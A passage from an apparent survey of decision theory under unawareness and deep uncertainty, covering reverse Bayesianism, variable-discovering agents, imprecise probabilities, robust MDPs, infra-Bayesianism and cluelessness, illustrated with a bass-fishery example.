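Suppose the manager also knows all logical truths, and is unaware of the scarcity of herring. Call this gap in his awareness G. By the last principle he is unaware of G, and so doesn't know that he doesn't know G. But he can never know of a gap in his own awareness, so "the manager doesn't know G" is true in every state. In a standard model, a statement that is true in every state is the same event as a logical truth, so the manager knows that he doesn't know G. This is a contradiction, so he can't be unaware of anything. With weaker assumptions about logical knowledge, an agent can be unaware of something only if it knows nothing.

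Fritz and Lederman accept the proof but not the conclusion people drew from it. The proof requires the three principles to hold in every state of the model, and some states only represent what an agent can't rule out. An economist studying rational traders who doubt each other's rationality has to include states with irrational traders, without predicting that any exist. Likewise, modelers usually represent a manager who doesn't know that he doesn't know G by including a state in which he does know G. That state violates the principle that nobody knows of such a gap, but the model isn't meant to predict that situation. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model in which all the principles hold in the real state and the agent there is unaware of something.

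They also prove a new impossibility result whose assumptions need to hold only in the real state. Suppose that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of each part, and that anyone aware of "not A" is aware of A. In a standard model, "the bass are declining" is the same event as "the bass are declining, and herring are either scarce or not scarce". A manager aware of the decline is therefore aware of "herring are either scarce or not scarce". That event is the negation of "herring are both scarce and not scarce", so the manager is also aware of the contradiction, and hence of its first part, "herring are scarce". The same steps show that anyone aware of one event is aware of every other event in the model.

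Fritz and Lederman respond that being "aware" of something can mean attending to it, having the concepts to think of it, or being able to process it. In some of these senses, they argue, a person can be aware of a conjunction without being aware of its parts. This helps with the case of a manager who knows what herring are but has never connected them with bass. It seems to help less with an undiscovered parasite, because anyone who has the concepts for "bass and parasites are common" has the concepts for each part.

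Other theorists have changed the model. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, uses a family of state spaces with richer and poorer vocabularies. The true state belongs to a space that describes both bass and herring, but the manager considers only states from a space that describes bass. In those states "herring are scarce" is neither true nor false. Unawareness then has a distinctive effect on choices, because the manager ignores what an investment would pay if herring were scarce and also what it would pay if they weren't. Someone certain that herring are plentiful would ignore only the first. (A direct offer of a bet on herring would spoil the test by mentioning them.)

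These models describe an unaware agent from the viewpoint of someone who knows what it is missing. Innes and Lascarides point out that the models don't include a way for the agent to overcome its unawareness.

### Making room for a new possibility

Suppose the manager is trying to explain last year's decline, and gives overfishing a probability of 0.6 and bad spawning weather 0.4. A colleague then mentions herring, and the manager gives scarce herring a probability of 0.2. What should happen to the other two probabilities?

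In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the ratio between the probabilities of overfishing and bad weather should stay the same. The remaining 0.8 is split 3 to 2, so overfishing falls to 0.48 and bad weather to 0.32. The rule is called *reverse Bayesianism* because it adds a possibility and scales the rest down, which is the reverse of ruling out possibilities and scaling up the rest, as ordinary updating does.

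The rule does not determine the 0.2 for herring. If the manager had given herring 0.5, then 0.3 and 0.2 for the others would also have satisfied the rule. An agent could use a range of values instead of a single one, an approach the next section examines.

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, extends the idea to news that both reveals a possibility and rules something out. Suppose a patient assigns probability 1/2 to having disease A, 1/4 to B and 1/4 to C. His doctor tells him that C has two newly discovered variants, and that his tests rule out the second. Under Piermont's rule, A and B should stay in the ratio 2 to 1, and C should not become more likely relative to either. How far C falls depends on how the patient divides its original 1/4 between the variants. The rule allows an even split, which leaves A, B and C with 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. It also allows him to assign three-quarters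 of C's probability to the excluded variant, which leaves them with 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13.

Two papers from 2021, one by Anna Mahtani and the other by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, argue that even keeping the ratios can't be a general rule, because a discovery may be evidence about how likely the old possibilities are relative to one another. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, cites both for this objection.

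In Mahtani's example, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Suppose you give a probability of 0.2 to this person being the singer. If Bob and the landlord remain equally likely, each now has a probability of 0.4. But "a tenant is singing" now has a probability of 0.6, so its ratio to "the landlord is singing" has changed from 1:1 to 3:2. To preserve both this ratio and the one between Bob and the landlord, you would have to give zero probability to another tenant being the singer.

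A defender could restrict the rule to the most specific possibilities, such as Bob and the landlord, but the restricted rule still doesn't handle Steele and Stefánsson's example. You see your partner going into your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and conclude that they are probably having an affair rather than just being good friends. Someone then suggests that they are planning your surprise birthday party, which you had never considered. This should make an affair seem less likely relative to friendship, because good friends of yours might well plan a party together.

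A missing variable is likely to cause the same trouble. Suppose the manager is comparing "the stock will recover within five years" with "it won't". A scarcity of herring is compatible with both, so it isn't a third alternative, and thinking about how quickly herring recover could reasonably shift the odds either way. Piermont's rule permits either shift. When a discovery could be true or false under every possibility the agent had in mind, the rule places almost no limits on the agent's new beliefs, and Piermont compares such a discovery to a paradigm shift. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore more useful for discoveries that add an alternative to the agent's list than for discoveries like the herring.

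Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead use general principles to assign probabilities to any set of possibilities, such as favouring simpler hypotheses, and reapply them whenever its awareness grows. They acknowledge that this will often take too much computation. The principles also settle the 0.2 only if they are precise enough to produce a number. Agents that try to weigh all the consequences of an act face the same difficulty, as a later section discusses.

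### An agent that asks what it is missing

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that can discover new variables and actions with an expert's help. In the farming example, the agent grows barley and knows about soil, rain, grain varieties and fertiliser. One year the crop comes up deformed, even though the agent made what it thought were the best choices. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent then has to add fungus to its variables and fungicide to its actions, and work out how both affect everything else.

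An agent can infer from two kinds of contradiction that it is missing a variable. The first is in the rewards, which in these problems depend only on the state, not on chance. If two harvests match in every variable the agent knows but bring different rewards, they must differ in a variable it doesn't know. The second is in the expert's advice. The expert might recommend fertiliser over pesticide one year and the reverse in another year that looks identical to the agent. Since the expert is always right, the two years must have differed. The agent asks what was different, and the expert might reply that the temperature was high.

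The expert also volunteers advice when the agent has been doing badly for a while, but never introduces more than one new term per message. This limit keeps learning manageable, because the number of possible causal structures grows very rapidly as variables are added.

When the agent learns of a new variable, it has to consider whether that variable influences each of the others. By default it gives 10% of the probability to structures with a new link and 90% to those without, keeping the old ratios within each group. This is a form of reverse Bayesianism, which preserves the old ratios but doesn't determine the split between the groups, so the split is set by hand. The agent then discards its old records, which don't include the new variable, but uses what it learned from them as its starting point.

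Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten random problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and rewards between 0 and 50. It started out aware of only two variables and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence, counting both trials and messages from the expert. The table shows how much reward per decision each version was still losing at the end compared with the best policy, averaged over 100 runs:

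| Agent | Problem where the asking agent did best | Problem where it did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores signs of missing variables | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Asks, but resets its beliefs after each discovery | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Asks, and keeps the old ratios | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Keeping the old ratios helped in these problems, even if it has faults as a general rule. It also led the agent to discover an average of 19 variables, against 17 for the version that reset its beliefs. But even on the problem where the agent did best, its total reward over the whole run was less than 1% higher than that of the agent that ignored the signs. Each message from the expert used up a turn in which the agent could have earned something, and an expert who corrected almost every mistake cut the total reward by about 30%.

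Innes and Lascarides extended the method from single decisions to sequences of decisions. In one example, a robot has to fetch coffee and at first knows only how to move and whether its owner has coffee. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to or below the level the expert tolerates. A tolerant expert can therefore leave the agent ignorant. With such an expert, the robot never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because it was already doing well enough.

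The proof assumes an infallible expert who understands the whole problem. A marine biologist might come close to being that expert for the bass manager, but no expert can point out a variable no human has thought of. The bass also vary by chance, so two similar years with different results don't prove that the manager is missing a variable.

### Finding variables without an expert

Some recent systems work without the expert. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) presents one for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar video games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. The system uses the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to devise its own description of the objects on the screen and write a program that predicts what each action will do.

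The system also counts the results of each action on each type of object in each set of circumstances. The games involve no chance, so mixed results mean that the description leaves something out. Suppose clicking on a red square changes its colour six times out of ten. The system measures how mixed the results are on a scale from 0 to 1, and this case scores 0.98. It then looks for a distinction that would separate the results. If the six clicks that changed the colour were all beside a wall, and the other four were all away from one, the two groups score 0.54 and 0.65, and these scores would approach zero with more clicks. The system then adds nearness to a wall to the description. It also uses the counts to decide what to try next.

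The benchmark scores players by how efficiently they complete the games compared with humans. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% by itself and 78.4% with the full system, which completed 20 of the 25 games. Without the counts, the system scored 58.2% and completed 12 games. The largest losses came in games where it failed to discover a mechanism it needed, sometimes because it kept repeating familiar actions.

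This is real progress on discovering variables, but under favourable conditions. The agent can see everything it needs on the screen or work it out from earlier screens, whereas an agent with only bass surveys could not work out the number of herring. The method would also need major changes to handle randomness. The language model's training data presumably included many examples of buttons, walls and projectiles, so the model may be reusing familiar ideas more than inventing new ones.

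*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) presents a model for partly hidden worlds. The model can add hidden variables when a new task introduces new objects or dynamics, and it identifies the smallest set of variables sufficient for each task.

An agent can also find itself in a state that it never knew existed. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, give such a state the average value of the states the agent already knows, then let experience correct the estimate. They prove that the average reward lost per episode shrinks towards zero, at a rate comparable to the best methods for agents that know every state from the start. The set of actions is fixed, and the proof assumes that unknown states are very probably no better than the average known one and that the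 agent returns to a familiar starting point after every episode. In a fishery, the unknown state might be a permanent collapse. An agent that treated it as average would badly overestimate its value and would have no next episode in which to correct the estimate.

### Commitments made too early

An agent that expects to discover new possibilities has a reason to keep its options open, but it can benefit from giving options up when dealing with others. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and one who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

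Updateless decision theory builds on this idea. An updateless agent follows the plan that would have looked best at the outset, even if later observations make it unattractive. *Embedded Agency* points out that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise.

Macé and colleagues use a version of Chicken to show what can go wrong. Alice's opponent moves first and predicts her plan perfectly. Alice scores 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. If she plans to swerve when the opponent drives straight, the opponent will drive straight and she will score −1. If she plans never to swerve, the opponent will swerve and she will score 0, so she commits to never swerving.

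However, some opponents are "crazy" and drive straight on regardless. If the probability of meeting one is p, never swerving scores −10p on average and giving way scores −1, so committing never to swerve is worthwhile only when p is below 1/10. If Alice has never thought of crazy opponents, she commits without considering p. Then she sees a car coming straight at her, which she had thought impossible.

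A *closed-minded* Alice ignores what she has just realised and drives on, so she crashes if the opponent is crazy. An *open-minded* Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents at the outset, had she thought of them. If that probability is 0.2, never swerving would have scored −2 on average, so she swerves. If it is 0.05, never swerving would have scored −0.5, so she keeps to her commitment even with the car in front of her.

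An open-minded Alice can be exploited. A normal opponent who knows that she would settle on 0.2 can drive straight at her, which makes her think of crazy drivers and swerve. She then scores −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have scored 0. Macé and colleagues show that in general no rule can both follow the plan that looks best in hindsight and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They favour open-mindedness and accept that others will sometimes take advantage of it.

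They worry that early AI systems with human-level general abilities might race to commit themselves before their rivals do, and so commit before thinking of relevant factors, such as what the other side considers fair.

Fishing treaties pose a similar dilemma. If two countries fix their bass quotas for thirty years before anyone has considered herring, the treaty may bind them to keep fishing while the bass stock collapses. A clause that reopens the treaty after any scientific discovery would protect the bass, but it would also give each country a reason to announce discoveries whenever it wanted a larger quota.

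## How should an agent choose when it trusts no single model?

Once somebody has told the bass manager about herring, the manager still has to decide how much they matter. Suppose that under model 1 they make little difference to the bass, while under model 2 the bass depend on herring that are about to become scarce. The manager can set a large quota (act A) or a small one (act B). The total profits, in millions of pounds, are:

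| | Model 1 is true | Model 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| A, large quota | 10 | −8 |
| B, small quota | 3 | 1 |

If p is the probability of model 1, the expected profit is 10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8 for A and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 for B. The two are equal at p = 0.5625, and A is better above that.

The manager asks several biologists how probable model 1 is. Their answers range from 0.3 to 0.8, and the manager has no good reason to trust one biologist over another. An *imprecise probability* represents the manager's belief as a set of probability distributions, here one for each probability p of model 1 from 0.3 to 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion.

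### One estimate, the worst case, or agreement

The simplest option is to settle on a single estimate. At p = 0.6, A is worth 2.8 and B is worth 2.2, so the manager chooses A.

Under the *worst-case rule*, the manager rates each act by its lowest expected value anywhere in the range. Both acts do worst at p = 0.3, where A is worth −2.6 and B is worth 1.6, so the manager chooses B. These values still include the chance that things go well, because the rule uses the worst probability in the range rather than the worst outcome.

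The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes a third rule, *maximality*, under which you prefer A to B only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in your set. You may choose any option unless you prefer another to it. Here A is better at 0.8 and B is better at 0.3, so the rule ranks neither above the other and permits both.

Having no preference in this sense is not the same as indifference. A manager who was sure that p was 0.5625 would value the two quotas equally, so an extra 0.1 on A would make A the better choice. If p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the manager would still have no preference after the extra 0.1, because B is still better at the bottom of the range. Philosophers call such options *incomparable*.

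Many people choose as if they had a range of probabilities in mind. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes a version of Daniel Ellsberg's example. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People usually value a $100 bet on red the same as a $100 bet on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less for the unknown urn. No single probability of red can explain this, because it would make the two bets on each urn worth $100 in total. If the probability of red in the unknown urn ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet on that urn is worth $30 under the worst-case rule.

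This is evidence about how people choose, but it doesn't settle how they should choose. Some economists think people choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers the bet knows the mix.

A worst-case agent can sometimes do better by choosing at random. If it tosses a coin to decide between red and black, it wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so the bet is worth $50. Tossing a coin wouldn't help the manager, because both quotas do worst at the same end of the range.

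### Paying to find out

Suppose a herring survey costs 0.5 and will show which model is true before the manager sets the quota. The manager will then choose A under model 1 and B under model 2, so the expected payoff after paying for the survey is 10p + (1 − p) − 0.5 = 9p + 0.5.

| Choice | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at once | −2.6 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| B at once | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
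| Survey first | 3.2 | 5.9 | 7.7 |

The survey beats both quotas at every probability in the range, so all three rules recommend it, and nobody has to agree on a value for p. It would still beat them at any price below 1.8. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, state the general idea as Good's principle, after the statistician I. J. Good: if you can learn the result of a relevant experiment at no cost before making a final choice, you should always wait for it.

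Often no such survey exists. The manager could test the models by setting the large quota, since a collapse would show that model 2 was true, but by then it would be too late to choose the small quota.

A survey can also take too long to be worth waiting for. Suppose the manager can't set the quota until the survey is finished, and discounts profits by a factor of γ = 0.9 per year. If the survey takes one year, waiting for it is still better than choosing either quota at once, at every probability in the range. If it takes two years, waiting is worth 6.1 at p = 0.8, less than the 6.4 from choosing A at once, so waiting is no longer best at every probability in the range.

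Finally, both models may be false. If herring are plentiful but a parasite that nobody has thought of is about to kill the bass, the survey will support model 1 and the manager will set the large quota. We calculated the value of 9p + 0.5 by assuming that one of the two models was true.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The manager sets a quota every year, and each quota affects the stock in later years. A *robust Markov decision process* extends the worst-case rule to such a series of decisions. The agent has a set of transition rules P(s′ | s, a), called the *ambiguity set*, instead of just one. It looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected total reward over this set.

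To find that policy, the agent can adapt the Bellman update by using the least favourable probabilities in each state. Suppose a stock will be worth 100 if it grows and 40 if it declines, and the data put the chance of growth between 0.5 and 0.7. An ordinary agent that estimates the chance at 0.6 values next year's stock at 76, while a robust agent uses 0.5 and values it at 70. Both agents repeat the calculation for all states until the values settle.

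This method assumes *rectangularity*, which means that the ambiguity in each state is independent of the ambiguity in the others. If one unknown number affects several states, the value that is worst for one may be good for another, so the agent can't find the worst case one state at a time. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) that without restrictions on the ambiguity set, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all such problems. The best policy may also depend on the entire history.

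Treating the uncertainty in each state as independent is convenient but often wrong. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that shared parameters naturally link the uncertainty in different states. Suppose that in warm water a small bass stock has a 60% chance of growing and a large one 40%, and that cold water reverses the figures. The manager doesn't know whether the coming decades will be warm or cold. A stock that is small half the time and large half the time will grow in half of all years either way. But a planner who treats the two states as independent and prepares for the worst case assumes a 40% chance in both, which neither kind of water could produce.

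The assumption has a stricter and a looser form, which Ou and Bi (2024) explain in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* by imagining an opponent who picks the probabilities. In the stricter form, the opponent sees the agent's action before picking. In the looser form, the opponent must pick before seeing the action, which generally leads to less cautious policies. Grand-Clément (2024) shows in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the state-by-state calculation works in general only for these two forms. It also works for some sets with linked states, but only if the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

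For the looser form, Ho and colleagues developed algorithms that are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers. Solving this form now often takes only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary Markov decision process. Computing time is a much smaller obstacle as a result, but the independence assumption is no more realistic.

### Infra-Bayesianism

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and decision meant for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world. It combines sets of distributions with the worst-case rule. Diffractor presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, as joint work with Vanessa Kosoy.

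The proposed solution is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions that share some property, and it leaves everything else open. For example, a hypothesis might be that the bass population has at least a 60% chance of growing each year under a small quota. This can be true even if the world contains herring and parasites that the manager has never considered.

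In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove a guarantee for agents that learn in this way over many episodes. The environment may behave differently in each episode, and may even react to the agent's past choices, as long as it stays within the limits set by a true hypothesis. The guarantee limits the agent's *regret*, which is how far its total reward falls short of the best total that the hypothesis would have let it secure in the worst case. In problems with a finite number of states and actions, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes roughly halve the average shortfall per episode. If several hypotheses are true, the guarantee covers the most favourable of them. For example, if the bass have at least a 60% chance of growing, they also have at least a 50% chance, but the agent won't settle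 for what it could secure under the weaker hypothesis.

Appel and Kosoy deliberately chose a modest standard. They cite a proof that regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one with a similar guarantee exists. The guarantee also relies on each episode starting afresh, but a collapsed fishery can't be reset.

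*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, for problems where the state doesn't change. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of taking away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead prepares for the worse case.

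| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made it lose a lot of reward. A regret of 39.6 equals the reward lost by choosing the worse lever 99 times.

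The Bayesian's prior had to be extremely wrong to do this much damage. The reported losses imply that an agent loses 9.6 points on average by pulling the dangerous lever in a risky world, and 0.4 by avoiding it in a safe one. Once it knew which lever was which, a Bayesian who gave the risky world more than a 4% chance would therefore have avoided the dangerous lever too.

### Robust decision making

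People who plan for rivers or coastlines may be unable to agree even on a set of distributions. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *deep uncertainty* for planning in which objectives conflict, the results of decisions are unpredictable, and nobody can determine how likely future conditions are.

The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, developed *robust decision making* for such cases. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with planning around a best-estimate future. Analysts simulate each candidate plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without having to estimate how likely each one is. They look for conditions common to the failures, revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and rerun the simulations.

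For the fishery, the simulations might show that a large quota nearly always fails if herring fall below half their present number, and rarely fails otherwise. The manager could then set a large quota but cut it as soon as herring approach that level. Similarly, in the two-quota example, A is better when p is above 0.5625. The biologists then only have to say whether model 2 has more than about a 44% chance of being true, which is easier than agreeing on an exact probability.

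The federal Bureau of Reclamation has used methods of this kind on the Colorado River, which supplies water to seven US states, since a 2012 study of supply and demand (Smith and Zeff, 2023, *Using RiverSMART and Cloud Computing to Support Long-Term Policy Exploration*). The magazine Scientia (2018) reports that the analysis helped an often contentious group of parties agree on where the river system was vulnerable and explore hundreds of options. Agreement is valuable, but it doesn't show that the river has fared better than it would have under conventional planning. The simulated futures also come from a model, so they all leave out any important variable that the model leaves out.

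### Is the worst-case rule too cautious?

If the manager widened the range to every p from 0 to 1, the worst-case rule would compare only the worst outcomes, −8 and 1. The manager would then choose the small quota, however much the large one would pay under model 1.

Small uncertainties can also grow large over a long plan. If the chance of avoiding collapse is between 95% and 99% each year, the chance of avoiding it for thirty years is between 21% and 74%. A worst-case planner uses the 21%.

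But the rule doesn't always favour doing less. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément and Goyal, 2020) studies when hospitals should move patients from a ward to intensive care before their condition becomes critical. The policy that did best in the worst case moved patients more aggressively than the policy based on the best estimates.

A manager who finds the rule too pessimistic can instead minimise the largest possible regret, which here is the expected profit lost by choosing the wrong quota. Choosing A loses at most 4.2 (at p = 0.3) and choosing B loses at most 3.8 (at p = 0.8), so B is narrowly better. If the range went up to 0.85, choosing B could lose 4.6, and the manager would choose A. The worst-case rule would still favour B, because the top of the range doesn't affect that rule in this example.

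### Where do the edges of the set come from?

Under the worst-case rule, the manager chooses A if the range starts at 0.57 and B if it starts at 0.56, a difference no biologist could detect. The choice also switches between those values when the manager uses a single estimate, but the range was supposed to make such precision unnecessary.

The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes a regress. If one exact probability is too precise, so is a set of probabilities with exact edges, and a set of sets would have exact edges too. The article's pragmatic answer is to use the simplest representation of belief that is good enough for the decision at hand.

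Hill (2018) defends an approach that accounts for how confident people are in their beliefs. When little is at stake, the manager might rely on a narrow range held with little confidence, such as 0.58 to 0.65, and choose A. When the stock could collapse, the manager would use a range held with much more confidence, such as 0.3 to 0.8, and choose B. This gives a reason for using different ranges, but someone still has to set their endpoints.

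A range can also be too wide to learn from. Suppose some new evidence is four times as likely under model 1 as under model 2. Updating every probability in the manager's range shifts it from 0.3–0.8 to 0.63–0.94, and A is then better throughout the range. But a range from 0 to 1 stays the same however much evidence arrives. A range from 0.01 to 0.99 is almost as wide, yet four such pieces of evidence would raise its lower end to 0.72.

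### Choices that conflict over time

Suppose one contract pays the manager 15 if herring return next year and costs 10 if they don't, and another does the reverse. A manager with no idea whether herring will return sees a worst case of −10 in each contract and refuses each one when it is offered, even though accepting both would have earned 5 for certain.

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets to argue that rational people must have precise probabilities. He claimed that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. Chandler replied that one kind of rule does forbid it. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made the same reply, and Elga has acknowledged this. A manager who knows that both offers are coming can also compare whole plans. Accepting both contracts is worth 5 whatever the probability, and refusing both is worth nothing.

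Keeping to a plan can be harder once new information arrives. In an example from Diffractor, you see a fair coin land and then say "heads" or "tails". There are two possible sets of rules, and you have no probability for either. Under the copying rules, you score 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the reversing rules, if the coin lands heads, you score 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If it lands tails, you score 0.5 whatever you say.

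Before the toss, the best plan is to always say "tails", which guarantees an average score of at least 0.5. Saying "heads" when the coin lands heads would lower that guarantee to 0.25. But once you see heads, each answer could score 1 or 0, so the worst-case rule no longer gives you a reason to keep to the plan.

An infra-Bayesian agent solves this by keeping a record of what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed the other way. Those earnings add 0.5 under the copying rules but only 0.25 under the reversing rules, so the agent has more to lose under the reversing rules and says "tails" as planned.

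Without such a record, a worst-case agent may even pay to avoid information. In an example adapted from the philosopher Roger White, someone who knows whether herring will return writes the true answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side. They hide the coin's original markings and toss it. Before looking, the manager gives heads a probability of 0.5, so a bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails has an expected value of 1. If the coin shows "yes", it has landed heads only if herring will return, so the manager's probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1. The range is the same if the coin shows "no". The bet's worst-case expected value is therefore −1 after either answer, and the manager would have paid not to look.

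This widening of a range after new evidence is called *dilation*, and it undermines Good's principle for agents with imprecise probabilities. The herring survey avoids the problem because it reveals the true model, which leaves no range.

### The case for a single probability

Defenders of precise probabilities point out that the manager has to set some quota. Maximality permits either one, so it doesn't help the manager choose when the models disagree, which is when the manager most needs help. A single probability always gives a ranking or a tie. A manager who chooses B also acts just like someone who thinks p is below 0.5625, so refusing to name a probability can seem pointless.

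But naming a figure doesn't supply the missing evidence. Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection can't make up for a lack of information. If the manager gives every p from 0.3 to 0.8 equal weight, the average is 0.55, which favours B, whereas the earlier estimate of 0.6 favoured A. If the evidence supports neither figure over the other, the choice of quota depends on an arbitrary decision about how to average.

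However, single probabilities are easier to reward. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues proved in 2012 that no single-number score can be strictly proper for imprecise probabilities. The ministry can use the Brier score to pay experts for honest probabilities, but has no equally good way to pay for honest ranges.

A wrong estimate does more harm when the agent doesn't get another chance. If model 1 were true in only 30% of cases like this one, a manager who relied on p = 0.6 would expect to gain 2.8 each time but would lose 2.6 on average. A manager who sets quotas for many separate fisheries would soon notice and revise the estimate, but one with a single fishery might lose it before discovering the error.

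A Bayesian can reply that the profit figures should already include this danger. If losing 8 would also close the fishery for good, the real loss is larger. If the real loss is 12, A is worth only 1.2 at p = 0.6, against 2.2 for B, and the manager chooses the small quota without any worst-case rule.

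## Can an agent that weighs all consequences still choose?

The bass manager's choice was hard even though only one fishery's profits were at stake. An *impartial altruist* gives equal weight to everyone an act affects, however far away or far in the future they live. Nobody can forecast most of an act's effects, and together the unforeseeable ones may matter much more than the ones people can foresee. Philosophers call an agent *clueless* about two acts if it has no adequate grounds to judge which has the better total consequences. Philosophers disagree about how often impartial altruists are clueless, and some think they always are.

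### When unknown effects cancel and when they don't

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that if the right act is the one with the best total consequences, we have almost no idea which acts are right. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and two thousand years later her descendants include Adolf Hitler. Nobody could have foreseen this, and Lenman argues that ordinary acts have far-reaching effects too. A small change to someone's day can alter when they conceive a child, and so which child is born. That child changes other people's days, and after enough generations the population consists largely of people who would otherwise never have existed. The foreseeable effects of an act are therefore a tiny part of the total.

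One answer is to judge acts by their expected consequences. Suppose helping a neighbour across the road does 1 unit of good, and the resulting changes in who is born do either a million units of good or a million units of harm, with equal probability. Helping has only an even chance of doing more good than harm, but its expected value is still 1, so it is worth doing.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts this answer for what she calls *simple* cluelessness, where nothing suggests that the unknown effects favour one act over the other. Helping the neighbour might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might doing nothing, and we have no more reason to expect one than the other.

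*Complex* cluelessness is a harder problem, in which we have some reasons to think that the indirect effects of one act will tend to be better, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, bed nets that prevent malaria save children's lives, which may change population size. A larger population might produce more new ideas or put more strain on farmland and water. These arguments concern different things, and we have no reason to expect them to balance exactly.

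### Bed nets or wishes

In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2021) applies this problem to the priorities of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. He mainly compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Effective altruists generally consider the first a far better use of money.

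Mogensen gives the donor imprecise probabilities and applies the maximality rule, so the donor should prefer one charity only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Suppose a donation saves one life if it goes to bed nets and none if it goes to wishes. About 8 billion people are alive, so if the bed nets also raised the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8 billion, they would cause more than one death on average. If we also count a trillion future people, an increase of one in a trillion would be enough. To prefer the bed nets, the donor has to rule out such an increase under every reasonable distribution, but nobody can estimate the effect of bed nets on extinction to twelve decimal places.

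The rule therefore permits either donation. Mogensen concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that takes the long term seriously without downplaying how uncertain we are about it. The result depends on both counting long-term effects and using more than one probability distribution. A donor who counted only the next ten years might find that bed nets did better under every reasonable distribution, and one who used a single distribution could rank the donations, though perhaps not in the usual order.

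### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises a more general argument that he developed in a series of essays the year before. It has three premises.

According to the *normative premise*, you can justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds only if you have reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself would give it a higher expected value. This idealised self has the same evidence as you but enough reasoning power to weigh every possible consequence. You don't have to know its answer or calculate anything, but a rule of thumb that favours the act isn't enough unless you can say why the rule tracks total consequences.

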